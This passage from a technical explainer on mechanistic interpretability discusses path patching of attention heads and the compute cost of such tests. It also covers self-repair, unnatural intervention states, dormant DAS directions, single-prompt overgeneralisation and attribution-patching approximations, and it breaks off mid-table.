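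Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the clearest effects. Patching any one of them along this route reduced the logit difference between the two names. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The experiment thus links specific upstream heads to changes in both attention and the model's output.

Wang and colleagues searched only the query side of the Name Movers. They did not search the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its key seemed unlikely to contain much task-specific information. Franco and colleagues later found such information in the key at the recipient's name, a "second item in a parallel pair" feature, and traced it to earlier heads. Searching one input of a head is therefore weak evidence about the others.

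Path patching can also test whether a proposed set of routes is complete. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, applied it to induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. They fed the original text through the routes that matter in the textbook account and unrelated text through all the others, then measured how much the model's prediction error changed on each token. On their scale, 100 percent means the error never changed, and 0 percent means the account did no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant.

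| Account of the induction heads | Narrow version | With added routes |
|---|---|---|
| Query depends only on the current token | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key depends only on the previous-token head | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| Value depends only on the token to copy | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

In the narrow version, the query and value read the token only directly. The added routes let them also read it through any first-layer head at the same position. The key's added routes run through all the first-layer heads, but now carry only the preceding token. The key score hardly improved, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took this as a sign that the heads also use tokens further back. Even for the best-understood QK circuit, in a tiny model, the simple list of upstream writers left about half of the behaviour unexplained. The figures also apply only to the text the researchers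 used, since they define a behaviour by its dataset.

### A logic problem in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters

In *A Implies B* (2024), researchers at Purdue University and Google patched queries, keys and values in much larger models solving logic problems. Each problem has two rules and three facts. For example, the rules might be "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts might be that A is true, B is false and D is true. After a few worked examples, the model has to find the truth value of C by writing a short proof that starts with the relevant fact. The correct first token here is "A", and the researchers studied how the model produces it.

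In their main contrast, they changed one letter in the question from C to E, which changed the correct first token to "D". They copied values from one run into the other, one head at a time, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "A" towards "D". Most experiments used 60 samples. They identified 13 heads in Google's Gemma-2-9B and sorted them into four families.

| Family (number of heads) | What the heads mainly attend to | Patch with a strong effect | Result without the family |
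|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating (4) | The rule that the question is about | Query | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving (3) | The letter in the question and the tokens just after it | Value | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing (4) | The relevant fact | Query | 0.17 |
| Decision (2) | The letter that answers the question | Query | −1.11 |

The rule-moving heads show why the separate patches are worth the extra work. Their outputs strongly affect the answer, so a test on outputs alone would group them with the other three families. But they attend to the same position whichever letter the question contains, and only the content they copy from there changes. The QK circuits of the other three families respond to the question.

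Changing the letter could not test the keys in the rules, because the rules come before the question and their keys are the same in both runs. So the researchers created a second contrast by swapping the order of the two rules. When they patched the keys in the rules section, the strongest effects came from key vectors used by three of the four rule-locating heads and one head outside the circuit. Two heads share each key in Gemma-2-9B, so attributing an effect to one of them also relies on the query patches and attention patterns.

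The last column of the table comes from a sufficiency test. The researchers ran the model on one prompt while fixing the outputs of all heads outside the circuit at their values from the other prompt, so only the circuit's 13 heads computed normally. A result of 1 means that the model prefers the correct first token as strongly as in an untouched run, and −1 means that it prefers the other prompt's answer just as strongly. With every head fixed, the result was −1.0. With the 13 heads computing normally, it was 0.94, about 94 percent of the maximal effect. Leaving out any one family of heads removed most of the effect. In Mistral-7B, a similar set of heads reached 98 percent.

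This is strong evidence that the 13 heads can carry the difference between the two questions. But the test frees each head's whole output, which depends on both its QK and OV circuits, so it does not measure how much the queries and keys contribute by themselves. The MLPs also ran freely throughout. The test also cannot detect a head that does the same thing for both questions, such as one that prepares the rules for later use, because its output is the same in both runs. The researchers accept this limit and define the reasoning circuit as the part that is sensitive to the question. They describe how to verify sufficiency for such circuits as a major open problem.

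### Counting the tests

The logic experiment tested whole vectors and whole heads. Checking which features match inside each head requires many more tests, as a count for a single prompt shows.

1. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads.
2. In a prompt of 100 tokens, each head computes a score for every position paired with itself and each earlier one. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pairs of positions.
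3. Suppose that a sparse autoencoder finds 50 active features at each position. Each score is then a sum over 50 × 50 = 2,500 feature pairs, leaving out biases and the autoencoder's error.
4. Any of these pairs might matter to the answer, so each needs a test.
5. Each test needs its own run, because later layers respond to a change only when they run.

Multiplying these numbers gives about 1.8 billion tests, which would take about three weeks at a hypothetical rate of a thousand runs per second. Each step of this argument can be answered, but most of the answers involve a tradeoff.

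Step 5 is the easiest to speed up. Graphics processors can run many patched copies of a prompt together, and each copy can start from saved values at the layer where the patch acts. This makes each test faster without losing accuracy, but there are still 1.8 billion tests to run. A researcher who cares only about one head's attention can skip the later layers and use a local counterfactual, which does not measure the effect on the model's answer.

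Step 2 could include only the five most attended positions for each query position, since most position pairs receive almost no attention. This would reduce the count to about 176 million, but it would also discard positions that receive little attention because a term in the QK circuit lowers their scores, such as the place name that would otherwise compete with "Sally".

Coarser parts save far more, and they weaken step 3.

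| What one test changes | Tests for one 100-token prompt | Time at 1,000 runs per second | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head's output at all positions | 144 | 0.1 seconds | Whether the effect comes from QK or OV |
| One head's query or key at one position | 28,800 | 29 seconds | Which feature in the vector matters |
| One feature in one head's query or key at one position | 1.44 million | 24 minutes | Which feature on the other side it matches |
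| One feature pair at one pair of positions | 1.8 billion | 3 weeks | How several pairs act together |

The intervention in the top row is enough for some questions. In Pythia-410M, a small open model with 384 heads, Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only prompts made of repeated symbols. Silencing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a different task, deciding which of two claims more written reports supported. Silencing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. The result helps identify which heads influence the answer, but it does not show that their attention patterns are responsible, because Li and colleagues intervened on the heads' outputs.

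Step 4 assumes that we don't know in advance which tests are worth running. Kramár and colleagues instead rank all the candidates with a gradient-based approximation and patch only the top ones. This catches false positives, but not circuit members that were ranked too low. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close parentheses, found that gradient methods did not produce circuits that reproduced the behaviour well. It used patching instead, and limited the computation by testing only attention heads and assuming that every MLP belonged to the circuit.

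These tests don't cover combinations, which matter whenever either of two features is enough on its own. Testing the 2,500 feature pairs two at a time, within a single head and a single pair of positions, takes 3.1 million tests. Testing combinations of whole heads has the same problem. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads, which form about 67 million subsets. To check that the circuit was complete, they wanted to remove each subset from both the circuit and the full model and compare how the two behaved. That was infeasible, so they tested only some of the subsets. The circuit and the model differed little for random subsets and whole families of heads, but a step-by-step search for bad cases found subsets for which the gap reached 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete, although it would have looked complete if the sample had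 missed those subsets.

### Three meanings of scale

A claim that a method "scales" can mean that it works on larger models, on more prompts or on smaller components of a model, and progress on one of these does not imply progress on the others.

A larger model usually has more heads, and each run takes more compute. Qwen3-VL-8B has eight times as many heads as GPT-2 Small and about 65 times as many parameters. If compute per run grows in proportion to parameters, patching every head once takes roughly 500 times as much compute. *A Implies B* covers Gemma-2-27B only partially because of a limited computing budget.

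*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that patching *k* components on *n* prompts takes a number of runs proportional to *n* times *k*. When Gandikota and colleagues tested 1,152 heads on 200 pairs of prompts, each kind of patch required 230,400 patched runs. Longer prompts also add computation, since going from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the number of position pairs per head about a hundredfold.

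Dividing the model into smaller parts increases the number of tests fastest. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, not counting pairs of activations.

The main intervention studies of attention so far each extend some of these dimensions and economise on others.

| Study | Model | Prompts | What a test changed |
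|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Many, from 15 sentence templates | One head's output on its way to other heads' queries |
| *A Implies B* | Gemma-2-9B | 60 in most experiments | One head's query, key, value or output |
| Gandikota and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 200 pairs to search, 500 to test | Whole queries or keys |
| Kamath and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One at a time | Selected features, in many heads together |

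Only Kamath and colleagues changed individual features inside QK circuits, and they did so for a few chosen features on single prompts.

Current tools involve the same compromises. CircuitKIT includes a method called ACDC, which removes connections between components one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the result too much. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, Seth and colleagues report that ACDC took 3,322 seconds, including evaluating the circuit, while a gradient method took 66. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports about five hours for ACDC on a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, using one Nvidia A100. CircuitKIT's recommended default is therefore a gradient method, which Seth and colleagues ran on six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. It scores each attention head at its output, so a high score could come from a head whose QK circuit matters or from one that always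 attends to the same place and copies something different.

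## Why a single intervention can mislead

If a researcher removes the aunt match from one head and Claude 3.5 Haiku still answers "Sally", the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may have compensated for the change. If the answer does change, the missing match may be the cause, or the intervention may have pushed the model into a state that no text would produce. Either result may also fail to hold on other prompts.

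### Other components make up the loss

Wang and colleagues noticed that when they disabled the Name Movers in GPT-2 Small, other heads began copying the name instead. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured the extent of this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time. To ablate a component is to remove or neutralise its output, which they did by replacing a layer's output with its output on other prompts.

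They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer if everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input they may depend on.

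The later layers had changed what they were doing. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. They occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause.

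Removing a whole layer does heavy damage, and the effect might have been a reaction to that. But Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found it when ablating single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as the drop in the correct token's logit expected from a head's direct effect, minus the drop that occurs. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

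Some of this repair happens without a backup head. Before producing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. The output of a head that promotes the correct token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor shrinks by 2 percent, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, which would hide the loss of a head that had added 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

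Another part comes from MLP neurons that partly cancel earlier outputs. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this cancellation, but which neurons did so varied by prompt.

Rushing and Nanda also argue that finding a circuit only requires knowing which components matter, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Those components may therefore still rank highest even if each measured effect shrinks by a large fraction. This is a reasonable defence of searches for the main heads, but it is weaker for components near the cutoff, especially if the model compensates for some of them more than others.

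These measurements concern the model's output. The steering experiment on the "Aunt Sally" prompt gives more direct evidence about QK circuits. Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half of the original 3 to 10 percent of heads when they froze the other heads' attention patterns. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts attending to it. Freezing preserves any attention the other heads already gave to "Sally", so it can only have helped by preventing changes in their attention. That supports their explanation and suggests that some of the compensation runs through QK circuits. But this was a side observation on one prompt, and they left a closer study for later.

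It is also in some tension with Rushing and Nanda's informal observation that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair. But the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku match on names as well as on repetition, so they may not be comparable to simple induction heads.

Freezing the other attention patterns estimates what the chosen heads contribute in a normal run, while letting them respond tests whether the model can still do the task without those heads. A researcher who only wants to know why one head attends to "Sally" can avoid much of the problem by changing that head's query or key input and measuring its attention directly, because later layers cannot affect it. Redundancy inside a head is a different problem, where two features each supply enough of the score and nothing has to respond to the intervention.

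Compensation may also be a by-product of how layers normally interact, even when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what different layers add to the residual stream in unablated models. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, it averaged about −0.2 for adjacent layers, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it.

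In those models, weakening a layer should therefore also weaken the correction that follows, and so cancel part of the loss. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small must have another explanation, and experience with that model may be a poor guide to how newer ones respond to interventions.

### States that no text produces

In the patching example from the previous section, a head at the second "Aunt" receives the query it would have had at "Doctor". The keys at all earlier positions are the same in both prompts, so the head's scores for those positions match its scores on the "Doctor" prompt. Only its score for the last position can differ, because the key there still comes from "Aunt". Later layers then receive the output of a head that used the "Doctor" query, in a residual stream where almost everything else still indicates "Aunt". Perhaps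 no text produces that combination, in which case training would not have prepared the model to handle it.

Rushing and Nanda compared replacing a head's output with zeros, with its average, and with its output on unrelated text. Of the three, zeros can change the size of the residual stream the most. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. The increase came from rescaling alone, because in this model the head's output goes straight to the final normalisation and no later head or MLP could have compensated. A researcher who looked only at the logit might have concluded that the head suppressed the correct token.

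*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push internal vectors away from their values on natural inputs. This is often harmless, because later computation processes the unusual vector as it would a normal one. It is harmful when the unusual vector activates a pathway that natural inputs do not. In constructed examples, such a pathway could produce the very result that the researcher's hypothesis predicted. Other constructed interventions seemed to work normally but changed the network's behaviour in ways that would appear only in other circumstances.

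A single intervention could falsely confirm a hypothesis about a QK circuit. For example, a researcher might believe that a feature at "Sally" raises the head's score for that position, and double the feature to check. The probability of the answer "Sally" rises, as predicted. But the doubled feature may also have activated an MLP neuron that never responds to the feature at its usual strength, and the neuron may have promoted "Sally" on its own. Measuring the head's attention as well as the answer would help, since the attention might have barely changed. Limiting the change to the head's QK circuit, as Kamath and colleagues did, would prevent the doubled feature from reaching the neuron.

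To test whether real models contain many such pathways, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) first planted some on purpose. The planted pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the model behaves as before, but the experimenters know exactly which interventions depend on them. The experimenters then looked for individual units active outside their normal range to identify which successful interventions had worked through a planted pathway. This check scored between 0.82 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, provided the pathway visibly affected individual units. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the same kind of check flagged at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions.

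This is the best available reply to the worry about unnatural states, and it is fairly strong for the interventions tested. It shows that interventions that push the model outside its natural range do not usually succeed by the wrong route. But the check could miss a pathway that spreads small changes over many units, so the true rate may be higher than 0.8 percent.

Researchers can also reduce the risk in advance. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros as replacement values, holding the normalisation fixed during the intervention, and patching a single path between components where possible. Using several replacement prompts also helps, since the prompt chosen for a single patch can make its measured effect misleading. McGrath and colleagues drew their replacement values from 15 prompts and found that the effects differed substantially between them, even though the ablation worked as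 intended on average.

### A direction that was dormant

A feature is a direction, so testing a feature means patching along one direction and leaving the rest of the vector alone. If *v* is a direction of length 1, the patch is

patched vector = original + (p_other − p_original) v

where the p's measure how far the vector from each run extends along *v*. Researchers often find *v* with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction whose patches change the model's answer in the desired way.

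Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model does not use. Their smallest example is a network that turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers (*x*, 0, *x*), then adds twice the second to the third to output *x*. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

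If the input is 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1). Patching from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers changes them to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change the third number, which normally carries the input. The first number differs between the two inputs, and the patch moved part of that difference into the second number, which is 0 for both.

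Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They looked for the direction that carries information to the Name Movers about whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. Using DAS, they found one candidate in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model, on average, gives the wrong name a higher logit.

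| What the patch replaced | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the next step can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

An MLP in this model computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions inside it have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the MLP direction that lies along these directions eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the correct name. A direction that carried the information should have passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

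The residual-stream direction passed, and its effect works through attention. In this case, "readable" means readable by the query weights of the three Name Movers. Makelov and colleagues also calculated, without running DAS, which direction would most strongly shift those heads' attention scores from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, whereas two random directions would typically give about 0.03. This is good evidence for a feature on the query side of a QK circuit, because the patch, the weights and the attention scores all support the same direction.

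A search aimed at one head could still go wrong in the way the MLP search did. In GPT-2 Small, a head's query weights turn 768 numbers into 64, so at least 704 independent directions in the input have no effect on the query. DAS, applied to this input, could combine one of these directions that varies between prompts with another direction that affects the query but normally stays constant. The patch would then change the head's attention, and the researcher would credit a feature that normally has no effect on where the head attends.

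Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to calling any of this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a real distributed representation will often lie partly in directions that later steps cannot read, because nothing forces it to line up with the directions they can read. In the three-number network, they apply the test of removing the unreadable part to the third number, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They calculate that the patch from 5 into 1 then produces only 1.8, so the test rejects the correct answer.

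That calculation depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the vector shorter than length 1 after they remove the unreadable part. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5. They suggest in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but here it removes the problem. Even with rescaling, the test cannot tell good directions from bad ones in this network, because the network has only one readable direction. The direction halfway between the first and second numbers also gives 5 after the same treatment. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden numbers swaps the two directions.

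The results in GPT-2 therefore matter more than those in the toy network. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a null result. They also show that the percentage reduction in logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 percent, although nothing of interest has changed.

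GPT-2 was much more confident than that on this task, with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. Reducing that difference by 46.7 percent would lower the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a real effect for a single component. Makelov and colleagues had already argued, reasonably, in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so one need not change the answer by itself. The criticism is stronger for their experiments on factual recall, where they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may simply insert the desired answer and need not work for any other fact.

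The two groups agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the name-position information in the residual stream after layer 8 and hardly any in the MLPs. They traced most of it to the layer 8 attention heads, but DAS on any one of those heads changed no answers, and DAS on the two most important heads together reached less than 20 percent. Testing heads one at a time would therefore have missed a signal that was clearly present in the residual stream.

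*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* later measured how readily DAS exploits dormant pathways. When the experimenters planted pathways with visible effects on individual units, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on a gender task relied mainly on them. DAS still succeeded, mostly through the planted pathways, when they restricted its search to exclude the directions that really carry the information. Its optimisation favours whatever changes the answer, whether or not the model normally uses that route. In unmodified Pythia-6.9B, none of the restricted search's 2,232 successes showed the activity in individual units that would indicate such a pathway. DAS will use a dormant pathway if a convenient one exists, but there is little evidence so far that natural models contain many of the kind this check can detect.

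### Rules that one prompt does not reveal

Even when an intervention avoids all these problems, researchers can draw too broad a conclusion from it. Anthropic's study of attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how much a head's behaviour on one prompt can differ from its behaviour in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool that displays where a head attends across many texts, lets the user type new sentences, and splits individual attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

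This works well on some heads. One head did induction on rhymes instead of words. It attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream", while an ordinary induction head would need an earlier "gleam" to match. The query carried a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the key carried a feature for a line break after that sound.

Earlier work had described one early-layer head as helping to measure the width of a line of text, by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues browsed other texts and found two more behaviours. When the tokenizer splits a long word, as in "interpret" and "ability", the head often attends from the later piece to the earlier one. It also attends between the two pieces of a year, from "776" to "1" in 1776. To check that the three behaviours were distinct, they applied principal component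 analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed a separate cluster for each behaviour. Someone who experimented only on line breaks could have described that behaviour correctly and missed the other two.

Even within one of the behaviours, single examples suggested the wrong rule. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and three more digits. The feature pairs for individual years matched "the current token is 1" in the key with the year's last three digits in the query, which suggested that the head handles all of these years. When Luger and colleagues changed only the year in a prompt, the head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years.

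The attention patterns and the feature pairs gave no sign of this limit, and a careful intervention on 1776 would not have revealed it either. Removing the feature for "1" could have correctly shown that the match matters for 1776, but not whether it matters for 1987.

A third head, from the middle of the model, attended mostly between places, people and teams. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In a sentence Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. They suspected that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together, a behaviour they call same-set suppression.

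To test this, they generated 185 sentences stating that five cities are all in one country, when one of the five is not. The country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own in 98 percent of the sentences. A head that ignored the relationship would do so in about 20 percent. The head's weights explain the result. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have slightly similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights are applied, the average is −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and 0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere.

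Luger and colleagues then used the rule to re-examine a puzzling case. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The feature pairs showed a Zambian feature at "a", which an earlier head had copied from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. The attention fell to 0.08 when they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital.

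The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 overstates the evidence for suppression, because other replacements also reduced the attention. The median attention with the other 51 African countries was 0.27. Comparing 0.08 with 0.27 is fairer and still supports the rule, but less strongly. A researcher who had tried only "Zambia" could not have known this.

The result held in 98 percent of controlled sentences and had a clear explanation in the weights, but the rule still leaves the head's behavior on ordinary text largely unexplained. Many of the ordinary texts on which the head is most active did not clearly fit the rule, and some did not involve places at all.

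Kamath and colleagues could not fully determine what the last head does. They found that it selects answers to multiple-choice questions by matching a query feature for "about to give an answer" with a key feature for "correct answer". But none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and it also picked out relevant content when the model classified a text's sentiment or followed a dialogue between two speakers. In every example Luger and colleagues examined, the head copied what it attended to, but different features determined where it attended each time.

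The head may have one general behaviour, finding content that the model has marked as relevant, or several behaviours that look alike. Principal component analysis showed a single cloud instead of clusters. The head's key weights mapped several nearly perpendicular "relevant content" features from the residual stream close together, which favours a single behaviour. That is also Luger and colleagues' best guess, but they are not fully convinced because they had looked at only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to predict what the head should do on a new one.

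Franco and colleagues, who found clusters of different circuits within a single task, met a narrower version of the same difficulty.

### Which problems more computation would cure

Once someone has proposed a rule for what a head does, the limits of a single prompt are the easiest to overcome by running the model on more prompts. Checking the head on every year from 1000 to 1999 takes a thousand short runs, which is trivial, as is repeating a word swap with 51 other countries. But computation cannot supply the rule or the range of texts it should cover. For the answer-selection head, another million examples would help only if they led someone to a clearer description of the head or to a counterexample that ruled out a proposed description.

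Compensation by other heads is partly a computational problem. Running the same intervention with and without frozen attention patterns doubles the computation, and the difference between the results indicates how much the other heads respond. Finding out which heads can replace each other is much harder because it requires testing sets of heads. Even testing every set would not settle whether a head that the model uses but can do without should count as part of the circuit.

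Repeating an intervention with more prompts does little to prevent unnatural states. Averaging over many replacement prompts reduces noise, but if every patch creates a combination of activations that no text would produce, the average still reflects those combinations. Better replacement values and narrower interventions help more. Computation is useful for recording each unit's normal range and checking whether an intervention has pushed the unit outside it, but passing this check doesn't rule out effects through pathways it doesn't measure.

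A more powerful search can make the problem of dormant directions worse, because it is better at finding any direction that changes the answer, including ones the model never uses. The checks that exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2 took less compute. They involved removing the part of the direction that later steps cannot read, patching the whole component, and seeing whether the effect survived.

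## Fast approximations to intervention and the softmax problem

Patching every query and key in GPT-2 Small on a 100-token prompt takes 28,800 runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all 28,800 results from three passes through the model. It uses a linear approximation of each patch's effect, which can be badly wrong for attention.

### One slope for every patch

The method needs the same pair of prompts as an ordinary patch, such as the "Aunt Sally" text and the version ending in "Doctor".

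1. Run the model on both prompts and save the internal values.
2. Choose a number to explain, such as the logit of "Sally" minus the logit of another name.
3. On the original prompt, run backpropagation from that number. This is the procedure that computes gradients during training. One backward pass shows how fast the chosen number would change if any internal value moved slightly.
4. For each value, multiply the difference between the two runs by its gradient:

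estimated effect = (value in the other run − value in the original run) · gradient

Only step 4 depends on the number of patches, and it is a multiplication that takes little compute. Since Kramár and colleagues run real patches only for the components with the largest estimates, an underestimate does more harm than an overestimate.

### Where the slope is nearly zero

Take the head with scores of 12, 2 and 1 again. When only the score for "Sally" changes, the softmax becomes an S-shaped curve, and its slope at any point is

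slope = attention × (1 − attention)

At a score of 12, the attention on "Sally" is 0.99994, so the slope is about 0.00006. If a patch lowers the score by 10, attribution patching predicts that the attention will fall by 10 × 0.00006, or 0.0006. It actually falls to 0.42, a drop of 0.58, which is more than 900 times the estimate.

Measuring the slope at the other end doesn't help. The slope at a score of 2 is 0.24, which gives a predicted change of 2.4, but an attention weight can't change by more than 1.

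The method therefore does worst on the heads whose attention is most concentrated on a single token. Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and true rankings in Pythia-12B on a prompt where the model must name the country of a given city. The estimates ranked many queries and keys far too low, and for a large share of these, patching changed the attention pattern a lot.

Linear estimates are also additive, so they cannot capture the kind of redundancy discussed earlier. If two features each supply 5 points, the predicted effect is 0.0003 for removing one and exactly twice that, 0.0006, for removing both. The true effects are 0.009 and 0.58.

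### Recomputing the softmax

The improved method of Kramár and colleagues, AtP*, applies the straight line only after the softmax. For each patched query or key, it works out the head's new attention weights exactly, then uses gradients for the rest of the model:

estimated effect = sum over j of (new attention(i, j) − old attention(i, j)) × gradient for attention(i, j)

Recomputing attention with replaced queries means multiplying the saved queries from one run with the saved keys from the other, which takes about as much computation as the attention step of an ordinary pass. Replacing keys is harder because each key affects the attention row of every later position, and recomputing all those rows separately for every key would take computation proportional to the cube of the prompt's length.

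A shortcut avoids that by using the fact that changing one key changes only one score in each row, so the other weights stay in the same proportion to each other. When the attention on "Sally" falls from 0.84 to 0.21 in the earlier example, the other two tokens divide the remaining 0.79 in the same ratio as before, and their exponentials don't need to be recomputed. With this shortcut, the repair for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

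AtP* also includes a second fix, GradDrop, for effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a head directly adds 1.0 to a logit and a later layer subtracts 0.9 in response, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimate drops to 0.01. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, at least some of which avoid the cancellation. Its simple form needs one backward pass per layer, or 12 for GPT-2 Small.

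Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used ordinary activation patching as the ground truth and measured how much computation each method needed to find and confirm the most influential components. Attribution patching did better than the alternatives, including patching random groups of components, and AtP* did better still. For attention in the city example, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. The researchers recommend recomputing the softmax but leaving out GradDrop when averaging over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

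AtP* still misses some components, though in these tests they were a small minority. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the components outside the top 1,024 and calculate how large the effect of a missed component could be. In one test this bound soon came close to the effect of the largest component that AtP* had missed. But the bound applies only to individual components, so it doesn't cover heads that can replace each other.

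A more serious gap for QK circuits is that the repair applies only when the patched value is itself a query or a key. For example, patching the output of the previous-token head that marks "Sally" as following "Aunt" removes the mark and lowers the induction head's score for "Sally". But AtP* estimates the effect of that patch with an ordinary gradient, which still passes through the induction head's softmax where it is flat. A researcher could correctly learn that the key at "Sally" matters but miss the head that wrote the information in it. Kramár and colleagues discuss extending the repair to connections between components by recomputing the receiving head's softmax, but their experiments cover only single components.

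The AtP* paper's evidence is also weaker for tests of sufficiency. On the indirect-object task, AtP* looked notably worse when original values were restored into the contrasting run, and the paper reports no satisfactory explanation. The paper suggests using AtP* on features from sparse autoencoders but does not test this.

### Averaging slopes along a path

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each connection between components by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. EAP can separate an earlier head's influence on a later head's query from its influence on that head's value, but it uses the gradient at only one point and has the same problem with saturated attention.

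In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced EAP-IG (the "IG" stands for integrated gradients), which replaces the single slope with an average. In its usual form, the method blends the token vectors of the two prompts in steps, say from all "Aunt" to mostly "Doctor", and runs a forward and a backward pass at each step. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the value of interest. The table applies this to the head with scores of 12, 2 and 1, assuming that the score for "Sally" falls evenly from 12 to 2.

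| Where the slopes come from | Predicted fall in attention |
|---|---|
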